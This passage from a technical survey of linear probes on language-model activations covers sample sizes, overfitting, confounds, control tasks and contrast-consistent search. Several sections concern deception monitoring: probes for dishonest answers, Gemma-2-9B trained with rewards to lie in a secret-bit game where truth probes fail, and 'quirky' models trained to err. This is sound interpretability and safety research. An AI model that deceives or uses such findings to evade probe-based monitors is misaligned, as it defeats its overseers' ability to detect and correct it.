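The difference of means, the simplest method in the table, came second to last. Penalised logistic regression, the best method, beat it in all nine combinations, by 0.09 to 0.16. Whitening, which came last, rescales the activations so that all directions have the same variance, and this enlarges the many low-variance directions that consist mostly of noise. Penalised logistic regression lies between the difference of means, which logistic regression approaches as its penalty grows, and the widest-gap direction, which it approaches on separable data when there is no penalty.

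Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the best method. From this, Lee, Seo and Lim conclude that most of what the difference of means misses is covariance that is hard to estimate, rather than curved structure that only a complicated detector could find. Their conclusion is supported by the results of a small neural network with 256 hidden units, whose AUROC was within 0.002 of that of penalised logistic regression in every combination.

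Their title claims more than this. They call the signal a mean shift partly because detection fell to 0.499 when they removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations. This was almost bound to happen with a linear classifier, because the removal leaves both classes with the same average, apart from estimation error. In the two-dimensional example, removing (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.5. Yet adding that coordinate to the first raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. So the difference of means can be necessary and still be a poor detector by itself, and Lee, Seo and Lim do say in the body of the paper that it is necessary but insufficient.

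The penalty's contribution is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper elsewhere gives 0.950 for logistic regression without a penalty. A separate comparison on instruction-tuned models gives more consistent evidence, with a penalty a thousand times stronger raising the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957.

Lee, Seo and Lim also built twelve more elaborate detectors. Some track how activations change between layers, some translate activations into scores for words in the model's vocabulary, and one trains a network to ignore differences between datasets. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890, all below penalised logistic regression. The twelfth aligns activations from one dataset with those from another, so it has no score within a single dataset. These results need careful reading because the researchers designed the detectors to test particular ideas about the signal, not to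 compete with the best published systems. Several also discard the activations and keep only summaries such as their lengths, so they differ from logistic regression without being more general.

One of the twelve is more general in the strict sense. It joins the activations from three layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and fits a single penalised logistic regression to the combined list. Setting the weights for any two layers to zero would leave a probe on the third. The single-layer probes scored 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934, while the combined probe scored 0.870. Averaging the predictions of separate probes on five layers, chosen by cross-validation within the training data, worked much better and scored 0.954.

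The ranking of the methods depended on the amount of data. With 200 examples or fewer, a method restricted to three dimensions, the first of them the difference of means, did better than logistic regression on the full activations, but logistic regression did better from 500 examples upwards. The kind of text mattered even more. In a small trial with Qwen, the difference of means computed from prewritten answers had an AUROC of 0.477, about chance, on answers the model wrote itself, so this ranking may not hold for a model's own output.

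### Double descent and benign overfitting

Large neural networks seem to contradict this. They often have far more weights than training examples and can fit even wrong labels perfectly, yet they predict new data well. In some experiments, the error on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. They call it benign overfitting when a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. If very flexible models can predict this well, the case for narrow probes looks weaker.

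Linear regression shows how the second descent arises. Suppose that we fit p weights to n examples, that the features are independent and normal with variance 1, and that the labels contain noise with variance σ². When p exceeds n, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and we take the one with the smallest total squared size. The variance part of the error on new data is then

σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1

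With 100 examples, the variance is about σ² for 50 weights, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110, σ² for 200 and 0.11σ² for 1,000. Near the peak, at around 100 weights, a single solution has to fit every noisy label exactly, which requires very large weights. With many more weights than examples, the smallest exact solution can spread the noise thinly across the weights.

Error still splits into bias, variance and noise here, but variance doesn't always increase with the number of weights. Bias also returns, because with n examples and p weights, the smallest solution recovers only a fraction n/p of the signal on average. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the squared bias is 90% of the total squared size of the true weights, so the second descent doesn't make this model good.

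Overfitting becomes benign when the signal lies mainly in a few directions of high variance, where 100 examples are enough to find it, and a great many directions of low variance absorb the noise, each contributing almost nothing to predictions. The fitting procedure also has to prefer small weights, and new data have to resemble the training data. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson in their review *High-Dimensional Statistics*, that having many dimensions is rarely the real obstacle when the problem has a simple structure that a method can exploit.

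Data piling, in which the examples in each class collapse to one point along some direction, can be harmless. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) discusses directions along which this happens to new examples as well as training examples. As the number of dimensions grows and the number of examples stays fixed, such directions can classify new data perfectly. One of them comes from a discriminant with a negative ridge, which subtracts a constant from the variances, whereas ordinary shrinkage adds a constant. More shrinkage is therefore not always better. However, this result assumes that the number of dimensions grows without limit, and a language model has a fixed number.

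So a perfect fit to the training data or a large number of weights is not a reason to reject a probe. In Lee, Seo and Lim's experiments, the neural network had about a million weights and at most 16,000 training examples, yet it did as well as penalised logistic regression, though no better. They trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training and so limits how closely the network fits the data.

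Many probes, however, work with a few thousand dimensions and a few thousand examples, which is close to the peak. For classifiers, the peak lies near the point where a linear boundary can only just separate the training data. When the classes are easy to tell apart, that point can come at several examples per dimension. This may be why the penalty helped Lee, Seo and Lim most on HaluEval, their largest dataset, with about four training examples per dimension. The penalty raised AUROC by 0.032 there and by about 0.02 on the other two datasets. Near the peak, a researcher can't count on overfitting being benign, and a penalty chosen on validation data is an easy safeguard.

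Benign overfitting is also a result about predictions. A probe can fit noise along low-variance directions without hurting its predictions, because new activations hardly vary along them and the weights there barely affect the scores. Those weights are still part of the probe's direction, so two probes can agree on nearly every new statement and point in quite different directions. This matters when someone adds the direction to a model's activations, but not when they use the probe only for monitoring.

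## How many examples does each method need?

For the difference of means, we can calculate how far the estimated direction is likely to be from the true one.

### From sample size to angle

Suppose a researcher averages n examples from each class and subtracts one average from the other. The result is Δμ + ε, where Δμ is the difference they would get with unlimited data from the same source and ε is sampling error. Each average has 1/n of the variance of a single example, and the variances of the two averages add, so the expected squared length of ε is 2 tr(Σ)/n. Here tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the within-class variances of all d coordinates.

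If the variance is spread over thousands of directions, ε is almost perpendicular to Δμ. By Pythagoras, the estimate then has a squared length of about ‖Δμ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n, where ‖Δμ‖ is the length of Δμ. Its component along Δμ still has a length of about ‖Δμ‖, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is

c ≈ ‖Δμ‖ / √(‖Δμ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n)

Take a model with 4,096 dimensions, and suppose that the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 and that ‖Δμ‖ = 4.

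| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.996 |

A detector using the true direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. With 500 examples per class, the trained detector is nearly as good as it can be, although its direction is still 45 degrees from the true one.

If k = 2 tr(Σ)/‖Δμ‖², the formula becomes c ≈ 1/√(1 + k/n), and reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 9 × k examples per class. In this example k is 512. The number of dimensions affects how many examples are needed only through the total variance, tr(Σ).

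Matched pairs lower k. If two texts share a topic and most of their wording, their activations share much of their variation, which cancels in the subtraction. When the activations in a pair have correlation ρ, the noise term is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts k to a quarter.

Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. If only 100 of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest barely vary, k falls to 12.5, and 50 examples per class give a cosine of 0.89. But if the total variance stays at 4,096, all of it lies in ten directions, and Δμ lies along one of them, then with 50 examples per class the error along Δμ is typically as large as Δμ. About one sample in six would give a direction pointing the wrong way.

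### Comparing two halves of the data

Researchers don't know the true direction, but they can split their examples into two halves, compute a direction from each and take the cosine r between them. The two sampling errors are independent, so they are nearly perpendicular to each other as well as to Δμ. The product of the two estimates is therefore about ‖Δμ‖², and with n examples per class in each half,

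r ≈ 1/(1 + k/n) = c²

The agreement between the halves, r, is the square of each half's cosine with the true direction. If r is 0.49, each half's cosine is about 0.7. The full sample has twice as many examples, so its cosine is higher, at √(2r/(1 + r)), or 0.81. The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the agreement between its halves.

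*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for sentiment directions in four models. Each language had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics. All the pairs on a topic went into the same half, because a topic in both halves would have inflated the agreement. With about 30 pairs per half, agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. By the formula, the Yoruba directions had cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.6 with the true directions. Probes at the same layers still classified 63% to 74% of the Yoruba messages correctly.

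The difference of means was also more reproducible than the weights of a logistic regression probe in all 23 comparisons. In the largest model, the agreement between English directions was 0.81 for the difference of means and 0.40 for the probe, at a layer where a probe classified 99% of messages correctly. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where that method was most consistent and did not tune the probe's penalty.

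Agreement between halves rules out only sampling error, because a confound present in both halves will appear in both directions. In one model, the Yoruba directions at layer 2 had a high agreement of 0.943, but they were almost identical to the direction separating long messages from short ones, with a cosine of 0.997.

### Convergence on real concepts

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how the direction of a steering vector converges as matched pairs are added. He used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each dataset, he computed a reference direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and Braun concluded that about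 150 pairs are enough for most of them.

But Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so they shared some of its sampling error. Even if the pairs contained no signal, a subset of 150 would have a cosine of √(150/500), or 0.55, with the reference. Under the formula, the measured cosine is too high because it equals the subset's cosine with the true vector divided by the reference's cosine with that vector. Correcting for this lowers the cosines only slightly, from 0.90 to about 0.87 and from 0.95 to about 0.93. A dataset that only just reached 0.95 at 150 pairs would need about 225 to reach it after the correction, which is still fewer than the 250 that Braun used in his other experiments.

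A related paper, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied too widely to compare prompt styles, while vectors from 200 to 500 examples agreed at more than 0.99. Random draws that large from a dataset of 1,000 share many examples, so this figure is probably too high as well.

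In their largest comparisons, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (*From Stories to Features*, 2026) avoided the problem by using separate halves and quarters of their data. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as comforting and tormenting, and computed the difference of means in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the three models' medians.

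| Stories per side | AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between two independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, in matched pairs | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

As in the invented example, detection improved well before the direction stabilized. The formula also fits these results closely, with a k of about 9 to 13 for both unmatched rows and 2.5 to 3 for both matched rows, so matching cut k to roughly a quarter. For a typical contrast, reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction would take about 100 unmatched stories per side, or 25 matched pairs. That is far fewer than in the invented example, partly because these stories were written to display the concept and because averaging over a whole story removes much of the noise.

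The directions for truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. Directions tended to converge more slowly when the two sets of stories used similar words, which suggests that a contrast with fewer surface cues needs more examples.

Even with a large sample, the direction can depend on where the texts came from. Two language models each wrote half of the stories, and Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.87 between the directions computed from each model's stories. With so many stories, sampling error alone would have left the cosine above 0.99. Each direction still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly, and comparing halves that each mixed stories from both models would not have revealed the difference.

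The number of examples can also be misleading when some are near-repeats. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 500 activation differences per concept, from applying 5 pairs of prompts to 100 questions. For some concepts, the differences pointed in similar directions within a question but varied between questions. If all five differences for each question were identical, the 500 would give no more information than 100.

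### When positive examples are scarce

Often one class is much easier to collect than the other. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the expected squared error of the difference of means is tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋, where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the class covariances. Adding negatives shrinks only the second term. If the classes are equally variable and start out equal in size, adding negatives can remove at most half of the expected squared error.

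Wenkmann and Garreau proved a similar result for concept activation vectors. They held the concept examples fixed and showed that the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. The variance fell at about this rate in experiments with images, tables and text, and the difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time. But the theorem does not cover error from the concept examples, and a widely used image collection has only about 50 such examples per concept.

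A stable vector doesn't guarantee stable conclusions either. In many settings, the share of a class's examples whose score rises after a small step along the vector stopped getting more stable as N grew. For some examples the step has almost no effect, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of that effect. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the share over several smaller random sets.

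Scarce examples are a practical problem for anyone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this scarcity with two tasks, detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers. They trained probes on a few positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table gives the average gain in AUROC from using all the negatives, for the five best types of probe.

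| Positive examples | Spam | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.055 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.007 |

Once there were 50 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC. They still helped a little on a stricter measure, the share of positives a probe detects at a 1% false positive rate. On spam text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, the extra negatives lowered that share by 0.031 with few positives and 0.059 with many. So the gain may not carry over to a different kind of text.

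Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Expanding the set by a factor of 10 or 20 made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes learned the style of the generated text. The probe most similar to the difference of means, which compares an activation with the two class averages, was badly affected despite its simplicity, because synthetic examples shift the spam average.

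### What other methods have to estimate

The table below compares methods on the invented example with 4,096 dimensions. It includes the difference of means, the leading principal component (the direction along which the pooled activations of both classes vary most), and the discriminant direction computed with the plain inverse of the covariance. The last two columns use standard approximations for large samples in many dimensions.

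| Examples per class | Difference of means | Leading principal component | Discriminant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | about 0 | no inverse |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.61 | no inverse |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The principal component doesn't use the labels, so it can find the concept only through the extra variance that the gap between the classes creates. Below about 128 examples per class, noise hides that variance, and the component is essentially unrelated to the concept. Above that, it catches up quickly. *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) supports the point that dimension alone is not the obstacle. In the model it analyses, the signal grows with the number of dimensions, and a component's error settles at a fixed value even though the sample size stays the same. In real activations, the component may also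 miss the concept because something else, such as topic, varies more.

For the discriminant direction, estimating the covariance multiplies the cosine by about √(1 − d/N), where N is the total number of examples. Keeping that factor above 0.95 takes about ten examples per dimension, or 42,000 here. Shrinkage reduces this requirement considerably. The example also favours the difference of means, because all the variances are equal and there is nothing to correct.

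No comparable formula exists for distributed alignment search, which trains its directions on the model's outputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers, months and weekdays, trained it on 3,584 pairs of prompts per task and kept 512 pairs for testing. The study's search for training settings used an eight-dimensional subspace, which takes about 32,700 independent numbers to specify. To stabilise training, it started from directions within the main principal components of the data. The pairs were random combinations of prompts, so one prompt can appear in many pairs, and 3,584 overstates the amount of independent data. These numbers reflect what researchers do in practice, not a measured minimum.

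### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a method's performance on held-out data against the number of training examples. Suppose a simple method has an error of 0.07 + 2/n and a flexible one has an error of 0.03 + 10/n, where n is the number of examples. The constants are the errors that remain with unlimited data, and the other terms come from sampling. At 100 examples, the simple method has the lower error, 0.09 against 0.13. The curves cross at 200 examples, and at 1,000 the flexible method has the lower error, 0.04 against 0.072.

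*Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, notes that simpler classifiers typically improve faster but level out earlier. A review, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), describes a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees, which are more flexible, on 36 datasets. The learning curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression better on small samples and trees better on large ones. One common way to choose a method is to test every candidate on a little data, drop the weakest and repeat with more data. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, shows that crossing curves make this procedure less dependable, since it can drop early the method that would have done best with more data.

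In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how two kinds of probe performed on 20 language models with 32 to a million labelled examples. One was a linear probe on the last token at one layer. The other used every token at every layer and scored a text by its highest smoothed token score. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the first had 3,584 weights and the second 100,352. In all five families of models, the last-token probe needed fewer labels to approach its best performance. With many labels, the larger probe performed better.

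They needed new data to see this. On several public safety datasets, a probe was close to perfect with only 32 labels, which left no room for a better method to show its advantage. Wu and Wei therefore built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For the larger probe, they describe the error, 1 − AUROC, after D labels as

E(D) = E∞ + (0.5 − E∞) × D₀/(D₀ + D)

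where E∞ is the error with unlimited labels and D₀ is the number of labels that brings half of the possible improvement. For judging whether statements are true, D₀ was 8,200 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, and 240 in the largest, with 72 billion. The same probe on the same task can therefore need over 30 times as many labels in one model as in another.

The number of examples a probe needs also depends on the concept it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and measured how many were needed to reach half of the eventual gain. The median was 22 each for detecting high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

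Instruction following was not much harder to learn within one kind of conversation. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, such as unjustified refusals, the probe needed about 11 examples to achieve half of its gain, compared with 7 for the other two concepts. But it transferred less well to other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with only 0.80 for instruction following. The ordering was the same on real conversations. More examples of a single kind reduce the sampling error for that kind, but they don't cover how the concept appears in other kinds.

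## How can a method find a direction that means nothing?

A direction can separate the training examples without representing the concept. The cause may be sampling noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows. It may also be a confound, in which case adding more examples with the same confound only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

Suppose truth moves an activation by 2 along one direction, being long rather than short moves it by 4 along a perpendicular direction, and everything else adds a variance of 1 in every direction. If 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones are long, the difference of means is 2 along the truth direction and 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4 along the length direction. Its cosine with the truth direction is only 0.64, even with unlimited data. The discriminant direction reaches 0.95 because it gives less weight to length, which varies within each class.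 But if every true statement is long and every false one is short, length no longer varies within either class, and both methods return the same direction, whose cosine with the truth direction is 0.45.

### Separating any labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a straight cut can separate. In a plane, a line can separate three points under any labelling, provided they don't all lie on one line. Four points are too many. If they form a square, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, as with the tigers and zebras earlier. In d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points, provided they are in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on the same flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. For N points in general position, the number of separable labellings is

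2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. With four points in a plane this gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings.

A researcher with 400 matched pairs from a model with 4,096 dimensions has 800 points, far below the limit of 4,097, so an unpenalised linear probe can always get a perfect training score. Going slightly over the limit doesn't help much, because a flat boundary can still separate nearly all labellings of 7,500 points and half the labellings of 8,194, though almost none of 9,000.

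The difference of means also fits noise, because each training example contributes to its own class's average. With random labels, 400 examples per class and equal variance in all 4,096 directions, its training AUROC is 0.999. If the data vary appreciably in only 100 of those directions, its training AUROC drops to 0.69, while the unpenalised probe still separates the classes perfectly. On new examples with random labels, both methods have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

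### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out sentences can fail to reveal this kind of fitting, because new sentences often contain the same words as the training sentences and the probe can do well by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

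| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the meaningless ones. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting in such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity, but using fewer hidden units or a suitable penalty on large weights did.

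Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer does well partly because probes can more easily identify the word from it.

That explanation also points to a weakness of selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe predicted random tags with 74.5% accuracy and had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the false assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. Activations identify the word, so some of the success on the control task comes from the activations rather than the probe.

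A confound in the activations can also produce high selectivity, because it would raise accuracy on the real task and leave accuracy on the control task unchanged. So high selectivity isn't enough to show that the activations encode the target property itself, although Barez and colleagues interpret it that way.

Researchers who suspect a particular confound can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning, copied into another run, will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well the probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels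 among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, on average by 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so their predictions depended on more than position.

### Testing against a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested a very large number of spots in its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 600 tests should give about 30 positive results even when there is nothing to find.

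*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. Its authors gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several directions in its activations correlated with sentiment at the 0.05 level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests is enough to remove such correlations. To deal with harder cases, the paper proposes running the whole method on B copies of the network with random weights and calculating

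p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Researchers can also keep the trained network and shuffle the labels, which tests whether the activations have any relation to the labels. The comparison with random networks tests whether training produced that relation.

With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores of the 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' scores were distinguishable. The probes were tested on held-out sentences, so they had not merely fitted noise. A random network gives different activations to reviews containing "wonderful" and "terrible", and a probe can learn that difference.

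Failing this test therefore doesn't mean the information is missing. In another experiment, the researchers randomised a model's layers but kept its original token vectors, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. A probe on those vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. A probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%, and one on the output of the trained layers explained slightly more than the probe on the original vectors.

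In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) built a baseline without a language model by averaging static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. After removing some irrelevant variation, he used a difference of means to separate sentences about pain from matched controls, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. The same approach identified twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Linear probes on the word vectors explained 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places, compared with around 90% for published probes on Llama-2. So a simple direction can pass a held-out test for pain by detecting which words tend to occur together.

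### Perfect aliasing

Researchers can measure the confound of word association separately. A confound that agrees with the concept on every training example is harder to handle. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

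On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. A probe trained on these trials could be detecting either, because the labels are the same for both. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Jayabahu used logistic regression, but using the difference of means with the same labels would leave the same ambiguity.

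He then trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them, and the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials labelled with the truth. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may have no such examples.

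When researchers compare conditions, they can apply one probe unchanged to all of them (a frozen probe) or train a new one for each (a refitted probe), and this choice can change their conclusion. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B with 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals. On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, frozen after training on a fifteenth instruction, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Anyone who saw only the refitted probes might have thought that this instruction made the model suppress the truth.

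Freezing a probe is not always safer. In another version of the game, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. This version also tested whether the probe in the main result might be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In one model that had to infer the bit, probes trained on both kinds of trial were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later probes were reading something the model had computed. But the models lied less reliably in this version, so the most striking result comes only from the game with a stated bit.

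### Contrast-consistent search

The ambiguity in this game comes from the labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels and so might seem to avoid the ambiguity. CCS is appealing because people can label what they believe to be true, but not what a model knows.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from each by adding "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, does the same for "No", and rescales both sets, so that a probe can't succeed just by telling the two words apart. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

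[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

summed over all the questions. The first term, consistency, is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second, confidence, discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. Researchers still need a few labels at the end to decide which side of the probe means "true".

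Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions is this consistent, although the method was based on the idea that few features other than truth would be. For example, if p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0 when a question contains the letter k, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms are zero for every question.

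The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute such a feature, but Cover's result shows that on a small training set it usually can. With 400 questions and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can bring the loss as close to zero as we like for almost every one of the 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to divide the questions into two groups. Subtracting the averages rules out only the two divisions that put all the questions in one group. The division the probe finds depends on how training starts and proceeds, and on which features are prominent in the activations.

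Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had found the sentiment of the reviews before, but with these words added, its accuracy fell to chance. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. Principal component analysis and k-means failed in the same way. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, all three methods predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment. Logistic regression trained with labels predicted the sentiment well throughout.

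In a subtler test, the prompts described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to have the same problem, since a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They also admit that their probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. In the earlier experiment, a probe could have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

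Removing one obvious feature doesn't solve the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the one between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why CCS works when it does. On statements about cities, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone 98% and the consistency term alone 70%. Consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where the activations barely vary, because every probability is then close to 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, which in carefully matched pairs often include the intended contrast.

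They therefore proposed measuring consistency relative to variance, by finding a direction along which the sum of the two activations in a pair varies little compared with the activations themselves. This problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random start. Accuracy was similar to that of CCS. However, the method still can't distinguish truth from other contrasts. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose pairs didn't isolate a single contrast.

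Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether CCS responds to the meaning of a negation. They ran it on 16 models with pairs of harmful and safe statements, some differing only by the word "not", and then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had represented the harmful and safe statements consistently, as they should if the negation mattered. In the other models they did not, so those models' original scores are weak evidence that the probe had found the intended contrast.

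### Models trained to make errors

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared how well different methods handle this kind of ambiguity. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained one "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets, for a total of 96.

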